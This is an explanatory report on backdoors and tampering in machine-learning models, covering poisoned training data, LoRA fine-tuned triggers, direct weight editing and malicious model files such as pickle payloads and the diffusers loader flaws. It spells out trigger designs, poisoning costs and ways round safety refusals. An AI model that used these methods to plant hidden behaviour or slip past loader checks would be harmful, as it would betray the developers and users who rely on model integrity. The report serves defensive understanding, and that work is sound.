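# Model backdoors and tampering: how they work and what threat reports show about how often they occur

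## What is a model backdoor, and which parts of a model can be tampered with?

A model backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works as its users expect. Planting a backdoor is one form of tampering, which is any unauthorised or concealed change to a model's training data, weights, file or settings. Another form uses the model's file to attack the computer that opens it, without changing the model's answers. Researchers have known since 2017 that backdoors in neural networks are possible. Whether anyone outside research has attempted one and whether any attempt succeeded are separate questions that each require their own evidence.

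### Weights, training and model files

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are long calculations that pass input numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the result. Even a fairly small image classifier has millions of weights. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the layers can run the model. In a spam filter of this kind, a rule such as "block messages about lottery wins" exists only in the combined effect of the weights, so an inspector learns very little by reading them one by one.

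Training sets the model's weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that first demonstrated such a backdoor, describes training as a search for the weights that bring the model's predictions on a set of labelled examples as close as possible to the right answers. The developer then measures the model's accuracy on a validation set of examples held back from training. Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, developers commonly fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own.

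Developers share a model as a file that usually holds more than its weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes packages that also carry the settings for splitting text into units and small programs that run whenever the model does. Developers upload these packages to public sites called model repositories, the largest of which is Hugging Face. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. The uploader is often not the person who trained the model. Large developers tend to release weights at full precision, and volunteers then round them to fewer digits so that the model runs on ordinary computers. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for these compressed copies, across about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face.

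### A formal definition

Let f be the clean model and g the altered one. Let x be an ordinary input, t the trigger, and x + t the same input with the trigger inserted. The attacker has chosen an output a. The model g has a backdoor if

g(x) = f(x) for ordinary inputs x, and

g(x + t) = a for inputs that carry the trigger.

The plus sign stands for any way of inserting a trigger, such as putting a rare word in a message, a sticker on a road sign, or a pair of sunglasses on a face. With a language model, *a* can be a kind of behavior, such as writing insecure code whatever program the user requests, rather than one fixed reply.

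Real models meet these conditions only roughly. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on attacks against tabular data, writes the first one as an approximate equality. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) states both in terms of probability. The chance that a triggered input fails to produce the attacker's output must be below some small number, and the loss of accuracy on clean inputs must be too small to notice. Agreeing with the clean model is a stricter requirement than preserving its accuracy, since two filters can both be right 98 per cent of the time and err on different messages. But checking agreement requires a clean model to compare with, which someone who has paid an outside firm to train a model doesn't have. In the situation that Gu and colleagues analyse, the customer tests the delivered model on private examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target, so the attacker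 only has to reach that target.

The line between triggered and untriggered inputs is also less sharp in practice. In a February 2026 post announcing a scanner for backdoors in language models, Microsoft reported that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and that in some models a single unit of text from the trigger was enough.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

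Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines attack success rate as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a spam filter has a backdoor that lets through any message containing the word "zeugma". A tester runs a clean version and the backdoored version on 10,000 ordinary messages, half of them spam. The clean version sorts 9,800 correctly and the backdoored version 9,790, so clean accuracy falls from 98.0 to 97.9 per cent, a difference that retraining without tampering might produce by chance. The tester then adds "zeugma" to 1,000 spam messages. The clean version lets through 20 of them and the backdoored version lets through 970, an attack success rate of 97 per cent.

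Only spam belongs in that second test. Legitimate messages pass the filter anyway, so including them would raise the rate even without a backdoor. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) likewise limits the condition to "eligible" triggered inputs. The 20 messages that the clean filter let through also matter, because they show that about 2 per cent of the spam would have passed without a backdoor.

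The example also shows why ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. If "zeugma" occurs in one message out of 100,000, about nine in ten test sets of 10,000 messages will not contain the word. In a test set that does contain it, one wrong verdict lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), attack success rate has become the main measure of a backdoor's effectiveness, and researchers typically design their attacks to make it high. An attacker outside the laboratory may not need such a high rate. If a backdoored spam filter let through only 30 per cent of spam containing the trigger, a sender who tried ten different messages with the trigger would get at least one through about 97 per cent of the time, assuming the filter's errors were independent.

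Experimenters measure this rate on one altered model, in a test where they supply the trigger themselves. A high rate therefore doesn't show prevalence (the share of models in circulation that have a backdoor) or how often real attackers get what they want.

### Three places where tampering can sit

According to Microsoft's post, attackers can tamper with either a language model's weights or the code that turns those weights into output. Tampering with the weights creates a weight backdoor, which means the model has learned to do what the attacker wants when the trigger appears. Tampering with the code adds ordinary malware, and a malicious model file can run the attacker's commands on a computer as soon as somebody loads it, even if the weights are untouched.

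Code here includes the description of the model's layers. Gu and colleagues point out that the simplest backdoor would be a second small network that detects the trigger and overrides the main network's output. In their scenario, the customer has fixed the model's structure, so the attacker cannot add a network and has to build the detector into the existing weights. An attacker who also supplies the structure can add one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists such "architectural" backdoors in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

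The third place is the settings shipped with the model. The most important of these is the chat template, a small program that combines the user's messages and the application's instructions into the single text that a language model reads. Fogel and colleagues left the weights of existing models unchanged but replaced the template with one that puts a hidden instruction before everything else when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent on average when the phrase was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. The package as a whole therefore meets both conditions of the definition of a model backdoor, although comparing its weights with the original's would show no difference.

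Although a template is itself a program, this report treats it separately from code because altering it changes the text that reaches the model, whereas malware in a model file acts on the computer. An altered template can take effect without performing any forbidden operation on the machine.

Security writers do not always distinguish model backdoors from malware carried in model files. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an overview by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro, includes among its types of model backdoor both files that run code when loaded and malware stored in the least significant digits of the weights. Neither technique needs to change the model's answers, so neither is a model backdoor under the definition above. A count of "backdoored models" that uses the wider sense could therefore consist entirely of ordinary malware.

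### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can alter depends on where they stand between the first training example and the final download.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor of data | Some of the examples that a developer collects | The weights, indirectly |
| Trainer | The whole training process, on a client's behalf | The weights, and code and settings if they also supply the package |
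| Insider | Legitimate access within the developer's organisation | Potentially all three places, subject to colleagues' checks |
| Re-publisher | A copy of someone else's finished model | All three places, in the copy |
| Intruder at the repository | Files stored under another publisher's name | All three places, in the original's stead |

An attacker who contributes data has the least power, because they can't control how the developer trains the model or be sure that their planted examples will end up in the dataset. But an attacker can get into this position cheaply. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change the content they serve.

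A malicious trainer can do almost anything to a model. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the trainer can add examples, change the settings of the learning process or write the weights by hand. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of training-time attacks, adds that the client never learns which data the trainer actually used. An insider may have similar control, and may also be able to tamper with the training program itself. NIST lists this capability separately and extends it to the outside software libraries that such programs rely on.

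Someone who re-publishes an altered model needs only an account on a public site. They must then persuade people to choose the altered copy, and Fogel and colleagues observe that users tend to take a high download count as a sign of safety. An intruder who breaks into the repository doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the altered file sits where users already expect the genuine one. Verma and Patel cite a 2023 finding by the security firm Wiz of exposed access tokens and weak isolation on Hugging Face's platform. The finding is evidence that an intruder could have got in, but it does not establish that anyone used these weaknesses to alter a model.

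An attacker who plants a backdoor also needs the trigger to reach the model later. In its discussion of classifiers, NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs when the model is used. However, the victim can supply the trigger without knowing it. Fogel and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose trigger is a natural phrase in the description of a programming task.

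### What a backdoor is not

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data, and creating a backdoor is only one possible goal. Cinà and colleagues distinguish backdoor poisoning from two other kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse overall, so it tends to show up in validation. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on particular inputs without any trigger.

Other attacks don't require changing the model. An adversarial example is an input modified so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong; Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine their own instructions with untrusted text, such as text from a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's words instead of the developer's. A jailbreak is a prompt that lets the user get round the restrictions on what a model will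 produce.

A backdoor can look like an ordinary jailbreak. NIST mentions backdoors whose trigger works as a universal jailbreak, and an observer who saw only the conversation could not tell such a trigger from a jailbreak that a user found by trial and error. The difference is that somebody altered the backdoored model beforehand. A strange phrase that makes a model misbehave is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless investigators also know something about where the model came from or how it acquired the behaviour.

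## How is a backdoor put into a model's weights?

An attacker who can only publish web pages has to plant a backdoor through the data that someone else trains on. An attacker who has a copy of the finished weights can train them further or edit specific weights directly. Researchers have made all three methods work in experiments, though mostly with small models or harmless payloads, and some of the experiments come from companies that sell security products.

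### Poisoned examples and the training loss

Gu and colleagues planted their 2017 backdoors by data poisoning. They copied a random selection of training images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies labels they had chosen, and trained a network on the originals and the copies together. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error rates on ordinary images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean network's. When the bright pixel was present, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 per cent of the time.

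The arithmetic of training explains why the two results go together. Write h(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. The loss ℓ is a number, never below zero, that is small when an output matches its label. Honest training looks for the weights that minimise the clean loss

C(θ) = Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the clean examples and yᵢ is the right label for xᵢ. The attacker adds examples that contain the trigger t and carry the attacker's label a. Their loss is

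P(θ) = Σ ℓ(h(xⱼ + t; θ), a),

where the sum runs over the poisoned examples. The training program treats every example alike, so it now minimises C(θ) + P(θ).

The total loss still includes the full clean loss, with the poisoned loss added to it. Suppose some setting of the weights has a clean loss at most ε above the best that honest training could achieve and a poisoned loss of at most ε. Its total loss is then at most 2ε above the best clean loss, and the weights that minimise the total do at least as well. Since the clean loss can't fall below its best value and the poisoned loss can't fall below zero, those weights have a clean loss at most 2ε above the best and a poisoned loss of at most 2ε. If ε is small, the trained model is nearly as good as an honestly trained one on ordinary examples and gives the attacker's answer on triggered ones.

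The argument depends on such weights existing, and they usually do, because the two sums require different outputs on different inputs. In the spam filter example, suppose an attacker adds 500 spam messages containing "zeugma", labelled as legitimate, to a training set of 100,000. Weights that ignore the word can fit those 500 messages only by also letting through similar spam without it, which raises the clean loss. Weights that respond to the word can fit them without that increase. If the attacker had chosen "free" instead, the false labels would have conflicted with thousands of correctly labelled spam messages containing that word. Gu and colleagues avoided such a conflict by checking that the corner they used was dark in every clean image.

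Real training only approximates the minimum, and a network has limited capacity, so the balance between the two sums matters. When Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of triggered images, the backdoor became more reliable, but the error rate on clean images also rose. The attack worked even when triggered images made up only 10 per cent of the training set. A malicious trainer can tune that proportion, but someone who only contributes data has to guess it.

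Gu and colleagues also looked for where the networks had stored the new behaviour. In the digit networks, some first-layer pattern detectors responded specifically to the trigger. The researchers then trained a larger network on 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger, and found groups of units near the end of the network that were active only when the sticker was present. Depending on the sticker's design, this network classified 90 to 94 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1 to 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for the network without a backdoor. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

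### How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text collected largely from the web. The loss splits as before, with next tokens in place of labels. No outsider could supply a tenth of this text. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a smaller fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent, but even that becomes an enormous amount of text as datasets grow.

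Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers a model learns). In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The largest models were therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest.

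The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. In its account of the study, Anthropic says the team chose this payload partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Payloads such as insecure code can usually be measured reliably only after more training for the specific task.

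Souly and colleagues measured the effect by having the models continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are on average. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed at every size.

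For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent of the data would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, although the curves are not identical. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model's perplexity rose by about 240 with 250 poisoned documents, while that of the three larger models rose by roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, perplexity rose by between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. Neither chart suggests that larger models were harder to poison.

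The two-part loss suggests that one reason is that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to teach the model what should follow the trigger or to undo what the poisoned documents have taught. Souly and colleagues mention that larger models may also make up for the greater dilution by learning more from each example.

They also checked that the result was not limited to gibberish. They took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they packed many into the same batch, which is the group of examples from which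 the training program computes a single change to the weights. The researchers hypothesise that the weights have to go through a certain number of successive poisoned updates.

Souly and colleagues also used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a more serious backdoor. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. An outsider would find fine-tuning data harder to reach. It often comes from contractors, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that there is much less research on whether attackers could infiltrate those contractors than on whether they could manipulate the public web.

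The study tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the largest models companies now run, and the researchers don't know whether the number of documents needed stays constant beyond that size. They also don't know whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training developers normally apply, because they didn't put the poisoned pretrained models through it. In the Pythia experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety restrictions than ones that produce gibberish.

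Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish enough pages for about 250 to survive the developer's collection and filtering, and the experiment gives no estimate of how many that would be. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty was already getting any of their content into a training set. On this argument, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The argument may not hold if the weights need many separate updates, as the Pythia results suggest. One very long page might not have the same effect as 250 short ones, unless the training program happened to split it up and scatter the pieces.

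### Getting data into a web-scale dataset

Outsiders can place content where model developers will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined two ways to do this and estimated what one would cost.

The domain purchases that NIST describes work because anyone who trains a model on a list of web addresses has to download the content, sometimes years after the list was published. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's compiler and its later users see different content at the same address.

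In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71 per cent of the data was hosted on expired domains. The share was 6.48 per cent in a face dataset from 2010. Not all of these domains were for sale, and their prices varied. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying domains for no more than 60 dollars a year.

Buying domains works as an attack only if people still download the dataset. To check this, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets they studied and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They used a strict test to exclude ordinary web crawlers and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

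They also simulated the effect on a model by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on it. An attacker could have controlled those images, which made up 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, for up to 1,000 dollars. The attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a chosen image, and over 90 per cent of the time when it was to get a chosen image flagged as unsafe. The buyer of a domain can't change the captions in the list, so the researchers picked images whose captions already suited their purpose. Neither attack used a trigger, so both were targeted poisoning rather than backdoors, but they show that control over the images alone can be enough to change a model.

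An attacker could get malicious text into training data by editing Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and the snapshot program copies articles on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time has little chance of being copied, but one made just before the program reaches the article stays in the snapshot even after volunteers repair the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens in this way. That would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models, which is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents had in the training data of the largest poisoned models. The estimate doesn't establish that the inserted text would create a backdoor.

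Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the domain attack by searching two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the list was published. They found no evidence of poisoning. They also warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now have integrity checks of the kind the researchers recommended, which compare each download with a digital fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the original. The 60-dollar figure is from 2023 and may not hold for those six datasets today. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still came without such hashes.

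### Fine-tuning a model and releasing it again

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can fine-tune a backdoor into it without having to get poisoned data past its developer. They choose the whole fine-tuning dataset, including the proportion of poisoned examples, and can test the backdoor before anyone else sees the modified model.

They also don't need the computing power that produced the original. A common economy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the existing weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted model uses

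W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A a short, wide one. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, training has to set only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of that total. The publisher can distribute B and A as a separate file, called an adapter, or add their product into W, which leaves a model of exactly the original size. The technique is routine and mostly innocent, and it works equally well with poisoned examples.

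The security company AISLE tested it on coding models in July 2026. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes giving the same backdoor to five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The trigger was a context, code from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), rather than a particular word. When asked to repair a security flaw, the model was meant to insert one extra line if the code came from the kernel, and otherwise to make only the repair. The extra line did no damage, since it only printed the word "Hacked" in a log.

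Most runs used 2,500 training examples, of which 802 contained the payload. Many of the rest showed the same bugs and repairs in other software, including other operating systems, so that the model would learn to react to Linux rather than to every program written in the same language. Training took 14 minutes to a few hours on a single graphics processor, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

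He then gave each model 941 repair tasks. The extra line appeared in all 613 edits to the Linux kernel and in none of the 328 edits to other code, and all the repairs were correct. He achieved this with little effort. Four of the five models had at least 30 billion parameters, while the largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion.

All 941 tasks asked for a security repair, so the results don't show whether the models were "normal" on other kinds of work. If the 328 tries were independent, finding no failures is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. Because the contrasting examples contained the same bugs under the names of other projects, the models may have learned mainly to recognise the file path. Mada attributes the effect to both file paths and coding style, but his results don't separate the two. The figures come from AISLE itself,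 which sells a security platform that runs on models of the customer's choice.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes using LoRA to backdoor a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and then merging the adapter into the weights. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post about a model called BadSeek, reports creating a reliable backdoor with fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor. BadSeek's maker wanted a model that needed no adapter or special code, so he trained the altered weights to behave as the original model would if given an extra, hidden instruction. One version, used to filter fraudulent email, classified every message from his domain as safe.

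Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, reported her own experiment in July 2026. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make an open-weight model write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

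The French-language article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes the researcher from a post on social media. She first tested whether fine-tuning could change how a model formats names in JavaScript code, and found this very easy even when she instructed the model to keep the old format. She then built what she calls a real backdoor. She also found that larger models were easier to poison, which agrees with earlier research that Souly and colleagues cite.

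These accounts are weaker evidence than their headline figures suggest. Digital Trends doesn't name the model, give a success rate or describe a trigger. The French article calls the resulting code systematically vulnerable. If the model wrote vulnerable code whatever the request, it would be sabotaged but not backdoored, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. The figure of ten examples also isn't directly comparable with the 250 documents in the pretraining study, because a fine-tuning run is short and the person running it controls the rest of the training data.

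### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also change weights without training on poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues tried a partial version of this with their traffic-sign network. They imagined a user who downloads the backdoored US network and retrains its last layers to recognise Swedish signs. After retraining, the network's accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 per cent for a network retrained from a clean original. The backdoor had therefore survived in a weakened form.

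To strengthen the effect, the researchers went back to the US network, found the units that were active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights leading into them. With a factor of 20, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on triggered Swedish signs and to 68.3 per cent on clean ones. With a factor of 100, the figures were 30.8 and 59.4 per cent. Editing the weights by hand did strengthen the backdoor, but the stronger versions reduced accuracy on clean signs enough that a careful user might have noticed.

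Later methods are more precise. The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT, which the French company Mithril Security published in 2023. The company took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, and edited it to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a publisher name one letter different from EleutherAI's.

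Mithril used an existing technique called rank-one model editing, or ROME. This treats one grid of weights, W, as a kind of lookup table. When the model processes a subject such as the first moon landing, the layer receives a list of numbers k, and the product Wk carries associated facts to later layers. Suppose the editor wants the layer to produce v for that subject instead. The new grid is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

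where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1 and uᵀq is close to zero for the inputs q that other subjects produce. Multiplying out gives W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v for the chosen subject, and W′q ≈ Wq for the rest. These are the two conditions of a backdoor on the scale of a single layer. In practice, related subjects produce similar inputs, so the second condition holds only approximately and an edit can spill over into neighbouring facts.

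PoisonGPT fits the definition of a backdoor loosely at best. It gives its false answer when somebody asks about a certain subject, with no separate trigger in the question, which is closer to targeted poisoning. The payload is also a single false statement. Making a model write subtly insecure code in a certain context is a broader change, better suited to fine-tuning than to editing one association. Mada cites PoisonGPT as proof that tampering "has already happened in the wild", but a company put the model on a public site to make a point and then announced what it had done. The case is therefore evidence of a weakness in how people obtain models, not of an attack by a criminal or a state.

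### Access, cost and reach

| Method | Access required | Reported cost | Who receives the altered behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | Web content that a developer will collect | Up to 60 dollars a year for 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M | Users of any model trained on enough of the poisoned content |
| Fine-tuning and re-release | A copy of the weights and usually one graphics processor | About 30 dollars (Mada); under 100 dollars (Paxton-Fear) | People who download the altered copy |
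| Direct editing | A copy of the weights and a way to find the ones that matter | No comparable figure | People who download the altered copy |

The amounts in the table pay for different things. The $60 pays for getting data into a dataset, but a developer may not use that data, and using it may not produce a backdoor. The $30 and $100 figures are for a finished model that nobody has downloaded yet.

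Poisoned public data can affect the most users, because several developers may train on the same dataset and each of their models may have many users. The attacker has little control over which developers use the data or how many people use their models, and may wait months for a new model.

A re-published model reaches only the people who choose it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* makes this objection to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay on how little anyone can learn by inspecting weights. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect users whose software accepts only the original release. The objection is sound, but checking hashes protects fewer people where users routinely download compressed copies made by volunteers, as they do on Hugging Face, because they can't use the original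 developer's hash to verify a file that somebody else has converted.

An insider at the original developer could use the same techniques to reach many more users, by fine-tuning or editing a model before its release. The official file would then contain the backdoor and still match its published hash. The insider would need to make the change late or make it durable, because later training by colleagues might weaken it. A re-publisher doesn't have this problem, because they make the last change and can test the exact file that users will download.

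## How can a model file do harm when its weights are clean?

Someone who re-publishes a model can leave every weight unchanged and still attack the people who download it. The downloader's computer has to rebuild the model from its files, and an attacker can interfere with several steps of that process. Some of these attacks run malware on the computer, and others give the model a backdoor without training it further.

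### Saving and loading a model

A running model is a set of objects in memory, including grids of weights, the layers that use them and settings. Serialization turns those objects into a sequence of bytes that can be saved in a file, and loading the file rebuilds them. Some formats store only values, so the loading program just copies numbers into place. Pickle, the format built into the programming language Python, instead stores instructions for rebuilding the objects.

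A pickle file is a small program that Python runs step by step during loading. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some instructions create simple values, while others import a Python function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. Legitimate files need this ability, for example to call the function that arranges stored numbers into a grid of weights. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the operating system. The rest of the file can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

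Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, and almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues. In March 2025 they found that about 45 per cent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites their finding that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. The 2.1 billion figure overstates people's exposure, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safer format, and many users may never have loaded the pickle version. Repositories with only pickle files accounted for over 400 million downloads a month.

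### Formats that store only numbers

Hugging Face released the safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the values of the weights and a short description of how to arrange them. It contains no instructions to run, so loading it can't run an attacker's code the way loading a pickle file can. The format doesn't protect against a weight backdoor, because backdoored weights are also just numbers.

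Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, has by default used a restricted loader that still reads pickle files but allows only the functions on a short list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4 per cent, at least one model needed a function that was not on the list. The maintainers of one library, flair, had turned the restriction off so that their models would load. PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, works out a separate list for each library from its source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

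Running a model requires a description of its layers as well as its weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that with weights-only formats, users must instead trust whatever code supplies that description.

They also found that replacing pickle with a text format can leave the same weakness in place. Keras, another library for neural networks, describes its models in JSON, a plain-text data format. When Keras loaded a model, it looked up function names in the JSON and called those functions with very few checks, so an attacker could insert the name of a function that runs system commands. After the developers restricted the lookup to trusted parts of the software, the researchers found functions within those parts that they could misuse to turn off Keras's "safe mode" setting. They found six previously unknown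 flaws in Keras and Skops, a library for saving other kinds of machine-learning model, and each one let a model file run an attacker's code. Keras's developers have since fixed the three in their library.

### Code that comes with the model

Many repositories contain Python files alongside the weights, usually for a good reason. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a settings file can describe a model made of standard layers, but a new design needs code that defines how to use its weights. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known open-weight language model, includes such code.

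Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run a repository's code only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so it can read files, copy saved passwords and contact other computers. An attacker can copy a popular model, leave its weights in safetensors and add a few lines to the Python files. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms. The publishers of these repositories could attack their users in this way, but the count doesn't measure how many have done so.

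PyTorch Hub, a feature of PyTorch, fetches models from the code-sharing site GitHub. A single command downloads a repository and runs the loader script its owner wrote to build the model. According to Digregorio and colleagues, PyTorch Hub doesn't scan the repository or check that its files are the ones the owner published.

### The diffusers flaws

The trust_remote_code option protects users only if a library applies it to all the custom code it runs. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, did not do this. People download the library about seven million times a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published in July for the security company Zafran, describes the details.

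Diffusers loaded a model in two phases. In the first, it downloaded the files and checked whether the repository's configuration called for custom code. If so, loading stopped with an error unless the user had allowed custom code. In the second phase, it worked out again from the downloaded files which code the model needed, and ran it. This phase had no check, so any custom code that the first phase had missed ran without the user's consent.

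Zaban and Shani found two ways to exploit the gap. One used a naming mistake. When the user hadn't asked for any custom code, the second phase turned the empty setting into a file name and ran any file in the repository with that name. The check in the first phase ignored the file, so an attacker only had to include it, and the model could still work normally.

The other used the gap between two requests. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, and took the latest version each time. If the owner changed the repository between them, the library checked the harmless version and then ran the harmful one. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, and the method worked only on people who didn't already have the files. If a new download started every ten seconds on average, one change would have about a 3 per cent chance of affecting a user. An attacker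 with a popular repository could keep trying, although people who started a download while the harmful version was in place would see the usual error message.

A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, traces them to the same cause: the developers had put the check in the download function instead of at the point where the library loads code. When a user loaded a model already on their disk, the library didn't call the download function, so it skipped the check.

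Hugging Face moved the check to the right place in version 0.38.0, released at the end of April, so people who had updated were safe almost three months before Zafran published the details. Zaban and Shani don't report any attack that used the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives the flaws severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8, which measure how easy and how damaging an attack would be, not whether one has happened.

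### Backdoors in the computation graph

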